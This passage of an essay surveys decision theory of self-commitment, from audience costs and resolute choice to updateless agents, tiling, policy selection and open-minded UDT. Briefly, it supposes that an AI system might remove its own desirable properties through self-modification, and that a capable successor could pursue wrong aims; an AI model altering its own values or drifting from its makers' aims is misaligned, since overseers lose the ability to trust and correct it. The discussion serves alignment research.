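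### When other people set the price

The household could pick its own penalty, but a government's penalty is mostly the public's reaction. In an article on what she calls audience costs, Lohmann notes that some economists, such as Kenneth Rogoff, in effect treat the political cost of overriding a monetary institution as infinite. Adam Posen treats it as zero. Lohmann takes a middle position, because some breaches destroy an institution's credibility and others pass almost unnoticed. On her account, designing the institution largely means managing people's beliefs about how breaches will be punished.

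Leaving the penalty to voters can work better than fixing it in advance. If voters can distinguish a war from an election year, they will punish the government less for breaking the rule in the war than before the election, which is what the past self would want. But the past self then relies on the voters' judgement, and they may know less than the government about whether the emergency is real.

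It may also choose too weak a rule because it fears the penalty. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, point out that abandoning a stronger commitment to an exchange rate brings a larger penalty, which is a key reason policymakers hold back from strong commitments.

An exception can even bring about the event that triggers it. Suppose a government can abandon a fixed exchange rate at a cost of 5. Defending the rate costs 2 if investors expect the government to defend it, but 8 if they expect the government to give up, because they then sell the currency. The government therefore does whatever investors expect, even if nothing else about the economy has changed. Raising the cost of abandonment to 10 would prevent this, but the government would then also defend the rate through a real shock that raised the cost of defending it to 9.

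### Keeping to a plan without being forced

A person who can keep to a plan doesn't need a penalty to bind himself. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) imagines Ulysses walking home from the office to Penelope, on a route that passes a bar called the Sirens. He wants to go home, but he expects that he will prefer a beer when his friends call out to him. Elster would advise him to use a commitment device, such as taking another route. Verbeek asks whether it could be rational for Ulysses simply to decide to go home, and then walk past the bar because he has decided.

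The philosopher Edward McClennen called an agent that does this *resolute*, and he defended resoluteness on practical grounds. Suppose that, by Ulysses' afternoon standards, an evening at home is worth 10, an evening at the bar is worth 4, and taking the detour subtracts 2. If he can't rely on his own decision, the best he can do is take the detour and get 8. If he is resolute, he can walk past the bar and get 10. He can also still go in if he sees that the bar is on fire and someone needs help.

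When his friends call, though, Ulysses would rather have the beer. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed that an agent in this position should carry out its plan if it does better by carrying it out than it would have done by never adopting it. On this view, the borrower in the first section should repay his loan even though defaulting would now bring him 130, because he gains 30 by repaying and would have gained nothing without a plan to repay.

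A plan can be worth making and still fail Gauthier's test. A country that threatened retaliation and was attacked anyway does worse by retaliating than if it had never made the threat. Someone who planned to pay after a lost coin toss loses $100 by paying, and would have lost nothing without the plan. An updateless agent carries out both plans if they looked best under its prior, while an agent that follows Gauthier's test carries out neither. The second agent avoids some disasters, but it can't make such threats believable or win the predictor's prize.

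Verbeek gives a different reason for keeping to a plan, namely that the past self may be the better judge. His Ulysses takes his future preference for beer into account but doubts it will reflect the real value of the two evenings. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls yucky and has noticed that older boys don't. Mark also expects his preferences to change, but has no reason to think his later judgement will be worse, so he shouldn't decide now to avoid girls for life.

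To bind their future self with a plan, a person needs to know whether their present or future judgement on the matter is more reliable. They also need to know that their future self will be able to act on the plan. Verbeek says Ulysses should take the other route if he expects to walk into the bar whatever he has decided.

Philosophers have a deeper worry about plans, which they call *bootstrapping*. Deciding to go home changes nothing about home or the bar, so if Ulysses didn't already have sufficient reason to go home, it is hard to see how deciding could give him one. If it could, people could apparently make a foolish act reasonable just by deciding to do it. John Broome answers that a decision creates no new reason and only triggers a requirement either to do what one decided or to reconsider. Verbeek objects that this makes plans too easy to drop, since reconsidering always satisfies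 the requirement.

He accepts instead that decisions can create reasons. His example is a mother who has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides to give it to Peter if a coin lands heads and to Jane if it lands tails. If it lands tails, fairness requires her to give it to Jane, but only because of that decision, since she could just as well have assigned the sides the other way round. The example shows that some decisions create reasons, but it is less clear that it helps Ulysses, because when he walks past a bar alone there is no one else he has to treat fairly.

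### Loyalty to a plan made in ignorance

A future self has much less reason to follow a plan if the past self who made it didn't know the relevant facts. Verbeek discusses Govert den Hartogh's comparison of an earlier self to an authority. A patient takes antibiotics on a doctor's orders because the doctor is better placed to judge what the patient needs. An earlier self might have the same kind of authority, but on this view only over questions it was better placed to judge. A self that had never thought about collapsing roofs was not better placed than the later self to judge what to do after a roof collapsed.

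Verbeek follows the philosopher Michael Bratman in treating plans as *inert*, meaning the agent doesn't reconsider them without new information. Ulysses foresaw that he would want a beer, so wanting one at the door isn't new information, but learning that a friend inside has just lost his job would be. This lets the future self abandon the plan in unforeseen situations, but it also has to decide which facts count as new, and a man who wants a drink may treat something trivial, such as a band playing, as a reason to reconsider.

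New information doesn't always make it wise to reconsider, either. Verbeek points out that a future self under time pressure is likely to make mistakes, which is a reason to keep to the plan. Suppose that new information calls for a change of plan one time in ten, and that a hurried future self judges correctly 70% of the time. If every mistake causes a loss of 1, the average loss is 0.10 from never reconsidering and 0.30 from reconsidering. But if the loss from failing to make a necessary change rises to 20, the averages become 2.00 and 0.87. A resolute agent therefore needs some idea of how serious the surprise might be before deciding whether to reconsider.

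Bratman also proposed a *no-regret condition*, under which the stability of a plan depends on how the agent will look back on having kept to it. Ulysses will be glad the next morning that he went home on an ordinary evening, but probably not if he ignored a friend in trouble. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (Hinchman 2010) offers a counterexample to Bratman's account and reinterprets the condition as a question of self-trust. It describes a third, "twice-future" self that looks back on both the self who planned and the self who acted. Neither of those selves controls how the third will judge them, but Ulysses still has to predict that judgement while standing outside the bar.

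### A successor more capable than its maker

Ulysses at the bar is no more intelligent than he was at the office, but an agent that learns, or that builds its own successor, may have a future self that understands far more than it does. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call the resulting problem *robust delegation* in *Embedded Agency*. The first agent has all the power in one sense, because it decides what its successor will be like, but the successor has it in another, because it is much more intelligent.

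Updateless choice seems to be a solution, since an updateless successor does what the first agent would have wanted. This is fairly easy if the first agent lacks only observations. An agent that can already work out every consequence of its beliefs can draw up a complete policy before it sees anything. For example, it can write "pay on heads" without knowing how a coin will land. Its later selves only look up the answer, so in a sense the first agent makes every decision.

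This doesn't work if the later selves also reason better. They will prove theorems and notice connections that the first agent couldn't, and the right act may depend on any of them. The first agent can't hold a table with an entry for each thing the later selves might work out. Even a table of the sums of all pairs of numbers with up to ten digits would need 10²⁰ entries.

The first agent has to choose a program instead. A program for addition is only a few lines long, and someone who understands it can trust it without having seen the sums it will be given. But a program that reasons better than its author may be much harder to understand, so the author hands control to a more powerful agent that he can't fully check. If the first agent and its successor are never to disagree, a set of aims simple enough for the first agent to follow must still guide the successor once it is far more capable.

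A past self can bind its successor by aims without knowing which situations will arise or which acts will be good in them. But it must know what it wants well enough to express it in a form that a much better reasoner will interpret correctly. It also needs evidence that the program it has chosen will pursue those aims and no others. A mistake about the aims or the program could be worse than a badly chosen restriction, because a capable successor will find many more ways to act on the wrong aims.

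### Trust without predicting the acts

A programmer who writes a chess program stronger than himself can't predict its moves, because if he could, he would play as well as it does. He can still reasonably expect it to win, because he knows that it searches for winning moves and searches well.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, apply the same idea to agents that can change themselves. The paper uses Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's *Vingean principle*, which requires a theory of trust to allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do. The agent has to base its trust on more abstract knowledge of how the successor decides.

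In their terms, an earlier self trusts a later one if it wouldn't prefer to modify the later self given the chance. A property of an agent *tiles* if earlier selves trust later ones to keep it, so that it repeats over time like tiles across a floor. They care about tiling partly because an AI system might have a motive to remove its own desirable properties if those properties don't tile. Tiling is also a test of a decision theory, because an agent that would use its theory to replace that theory with another is, in a sense, inconsistent.

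### When an updateless agent has no wish to modify itself

In mathematical sketches, Demski and colleagues prove three results about updateless agents. In each, the agent has a fixed prior p and a measure of value u, and some of its acts are self-modifications that force it to take a particular act after a different observation.

The first result is for an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, picking the one with the highest expected value under p. It assumes only that the world is *fair*, meaning that a policy's value depends on the agent's outward behaviour. A world that rewarded agents for rewiring themselves would be unfair. For every policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. In a fair world the two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers the one with self-modification.

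Demski and colleagues consider this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so no self has to trust another. It is also unrealistic to build a powerful agent that decides its response to every observation in one enormous calculation.

The other two results are for an agent that chooses each act separately. After observing o, it takes the act a with the highest value of

E(u | my act after o is a),

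still calculated with the original prior. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and somebody erases its memory of the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a chance q that it pressed green the other time, green is worth 10q dollars and red is worth 5(1 − q). When q is below one third it presses red, and it may do so both times. An agent in this position could gain by modifying itself.

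The second result rules out such traps by assuming that if any policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its acts must also look at least as good by itself. The proof works, but the agent then trusts itself because it believes its decisions are good. Demski and colleagues call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

In the third result, the agent must reason about how it will decide. Suppose it considers a modification that would force its future self to take act x after observation o′.

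1. A finer version of fairness makes the modification worth exactly as much as an act that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing, given that the agent takes x after o′ anyway.
2. This is at most as good as the best ordinary act now combined with the best act after o′.
3. The agent expects to do at least that well if it leaves the second act to its own calculation of what is best. This is the assumption of *faith in joint argmax*, where argmax means the act that scores highest.
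4. It assumes that the act which is best after o′ by itself is also best in combination with what it does now, and it knows that it will choose by this rule.
5. So some ordinary act now is at least as good as the modification, and the agent has no wish to modify itself.

The result respects the Vingean principle because the agent knows how it will choose after o′ without having to know which act it will take.

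The argument depends most on the third step, which requires the agent's estimate of how well it will do to be at least as high as if it already knew its future act. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is, and they think it almost violates the Vingean principle. They also restrict each modification to a single future act, which cannot itself be a modification. They think they can relax this restriction considerably, but expect some limits to remain, because an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was a good idea.

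The model assumes that every self has the same prior and the same values, so its results don't cover self-binding by the smoker whose values change at midnight. The results also don't show that the agent's acts are good, because an agent with absurd beliefs would be just as content to stay as it is if it met the assumptions.

### An early prior that may be terrible

Demski and colleagues raise this problem themselves, calling the early prior "terrible" for an agent that still has a lot of thinking to do. They have in mind *logical induction*, a method that Scott Garrabrant and others developed for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. At first these probabilities can be almost anything, so a policy that looks best under them may be no better than one chosen at random.

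They use a version of counterfactual mugging to show how an updateless agent could avoid some of this damage. The predictor now asks for $10 on heads and offers $100 on tails. The coin is biased, and the agent at first considers every bias equally likely. Before the real toss, the predictor shows it some practice tosses.

In Version A, when the coin lands tails, the predictor considers what the agent would have done on heads after seeing those same practice tosses. If the chance of heads given that evidence is h, paying is worth

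100(1 − h) − 10h dollars,

which is positive when h is below 10/11. The agent should therefore learn from the practice tosses. With its initial beliefs, n heads in a row put the chance of another at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight heads in a row the chance is 9/10, and paying is worth $1 on average. After nine it is exactly 10/11, and paying is worth nothing. After ten it is 11/12, and the agent should refuse, because paying would lose it about 83 cents.

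In Version B, the predictor instead pays with a probability equal to the total chance that the agent would give up the $10, across all the practice tosses it might have seen. Refusing after ten heads would now reduce the chance of the prize in cases where the agent saw something else. The agent should therefore pay the $10 no matter which tosses it sees, just as it would if the coin were fair. This policy is worth $45 on average.

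The agent has the same prior and the same rule for choosing in both versions, but it responds to the evidence only when the predictor takes that evidence into account. More generally, an updateless agent acts as if it had updated whenever what it does in one case has a negligible effect on its prospects in the others. It could therefore keep its commitments where they matter and otherwise let later information correct a bad prior. To do this, it would need to know which of its acts other people will predict and what information they will use.

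Nobody has yet shown how to make an agent treat its own thinking this way. An agent that sees a coin toss has made a clear observation, but an agent that thinks for longer changes its beliefs without observing anything. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's complete list of beliefs as its observation. This makes the table problem worse, because a statement listing all those beliefs would be far longer than any the agent has considered. Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat that deals with the length, but they only conjecture that a few further conditions would be enough for the rest.

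### A slow planner and a fast actor

If an agent's earliest beliefs are terrible and choosing with its latest ones would lose the advantage of commitment, it might choose its policy somewhere in between, as Demski proposes in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. An agent with time for n steps of thought first thinks for f(n) steps, a much smaller number, and uses the beliefs it has by then to select a policy. The policy specifies how to use the beliefs the agent will have after all n steps.

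Suppose the agent has a million steps and chooses its policy after a thousand. If working out a digit of pi takes 10,000 steps, the planner doesn't know the digit and tells the actor to pay in the predictor's game. The actor can still use the digit for anything else. If the digit takes only 100 steps, the planner already knows it and may see no reason to pay. Stopping the planner after 50 steps would fix this, but the planner would then choose every policy with much cruder beliefs.

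The planner does not need to foresee the actor's situation in detail, since its policy can refer to whatever the actor later believes. But someone has to choose f so that the planner already has sensible beliefs but has not yet received the information it would do better to ignore. Demski offers no principle for choosing f, and calls the proposal a dirty hack that solves more problems than any other he knows of.

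He is fairly sure that it fails in the Troll Bridge case. An agent that wants to learn sometimes has to try a policy at random, as an experiment. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses as an experiment, but not if the agent crosses deliberately. After enough thought, the agent finds an argument that crossing deliberately would also be a disaster, and from then on it crosses only as an experiment. Each of those crossings ends in an explosion, so experience never corrects the mistake. Choosing a slower f only delays the failure, as long as the planner's thinking time keeps growing.

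Demski also points out that the actor is stuck with the policy once the planner has chosen it. A planner that kept learning, but much more slowly than the actor, could eventually replace a bad policy. Its commitments would then last for a long time rather than forever, which might be enough to influence other people. Until the planner caught up, the actor would still make the current policy's mistakes.

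### Doing what the past self would have chosen had it known more

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) returns to what an agent loses by keeping a commitment for ever. A predictor makes the same offer every week, based on a single coin toss that the agent lost. The agent can give up $100 each week, and if the toss had gone the other way, it would have received $10,000 for every week in which it would have paid. Under the agent's prior, paying is always worth $4,950 a week, so an updateless agent keeps paying and is $10,000 poorer after a hundred weeks. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay in the first week would feel foolish by then, especially if the predictor had used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

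That agent knew about both outcomes from the beginning. An agent that has overlooked a possibility is in a worse position. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls such an agent *closed-minded* if it keeps to its plan after discovering what it missed. An *open-minded* agent asks what prior it should have had at the beginning, given everything it can now conceive of. Among the policies consistent with what it has already done, it follows the one that would have been best under that prior.

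This is different from ordinary learning. Suppose Alice plays Chicken against someone who moves first and predicts her perfectly. She gets 0 if he swerves, −1 if she swerves, and −10 if they crash. He swerves if he predicts that she will drive on whatever he does, so she plans to drive on. Then she sees him driving straight at her, and realises for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and drive on whatever they predict.

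If Alice is closed-minded, she also drives on, and if he is crazy they crash. If she is open-minded, she asks how likely crazy predictors should have seemed before the game began. If her answer is a probability of c, always driving on would have been worth −10c and swerving for anyone who drives on would have been worth −1, so she swerves if c is above 1/10. If c is one half, for example, always driving on would have been worth −5.

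She doesn't treat seeing the oncoming car as evidence of which kind of predictor she is facing. If she thinks c should have been 5%, she drives on. A sane predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so the one she faces isn't sane, and she crashes. By her revised prior, driving on is still the better policy, because it loses 0.50 on average instead of 1. Open-mindedness lets her correct for the possibility she left out, but keeping her commitment can still lead to a crash.

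It also gives other people a way to exploit her. If a sane predictor foresees that Alice will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, he drives on just to make her think of them. She then gets −1 instead of the 0 that a closed-minded Alice would have got. She could refuse to revise her plan whenever revising it would make her exploitable, but then she would crash into the predictors who really are crazy. The Center on Long-Term Risk shows that an agent can't in general both follow the best policy by its revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation.

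Its researchers prefer the best policy. They argue that an open-minded agent defers to a version of itself aware of more considerations, and that it maximises the right kind of expected value even though it sometimes loses to exploiters. This seems reasonable if crazy predictors are fairly common, but less attractive if the agent mostly meets people who are good at planting new worries.

An open-minded agent doesn't need to have foreseen its situation, but it needs a way to work out what it should have believed. One popular rule is to keep the probabilities of the old possibilities in the same proportions. Suppose someone gave rain 60% and dry weather 40%, then thought of snow and gave it 10%. They would lower rain to 54% and dry weather to 36%. The rule provides no basis for giving snow 10%. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites philosophers who reject it as a general rule because discovering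 a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. For example, realising that it might snow could suggest that the air is drier than one had thought.

### Whether revision escapes the trade-off

Critics doubt that open-mindedness removes the conflict between the benefits of learning and those of commitment. An agent must still decide, based on its present beliefs, which discoveries may change its policy. In their view this is the same free choice as Demski's f, and no formula gives the right choice for every agent. An agent also never knows enough to fix its prior safely, because as it learns more about strategy, so do the agents it has to deal with, and the number of things it might have overlooked grows too.

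Defenders of open-mindedness reply that if an agent knows a specific reason why staying open-minded would do harm, such as an opponent who punishes it, the agent can have open-minded grounds for committing to a fixed policy. Without such a reason, they argue, it has no grounds for expecting open-mindedness to do more harm than good. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded if a fixed policy needed less computation, if it expected its own later beliefs or values to be corrupted, or if other agents found a fixed policy easier to predict.

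The first part of this reply is convincing in some cases, since an agent can sometimes see that a particular opponent will exploit it. The second part is weaker, because an agent that has often had harmful surprises may have good general evidence that it is overlooking something, even if it can't say what. But the agent can't use that evidence to decide whether to be more or less open to revision, because an unknown danger could come from a rigid policy or from an opponent who exploits a flexible one.

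Some defenders also think the conflict is partly about timing. An agent can first choose a simple policy that other agents can easily understand and respond to, then immediately apply everything it knows. This would help if the difficulty was that others couldn't follow the agent's reasoning, but not if the simple policy came from a bad prior.

Even a perfect rule for revising priors would not control a future self with different values. A smoker at midnight can always say that he hadn't imagined that morning how stressful the evening would be, and that he would have allowed himself a cigarette if he had. This will sometimes be true, but if he applies the rule himself, his desire for the cigarette can bias his judgement of what counts as a new possibility and what his earlier self would have made of it.
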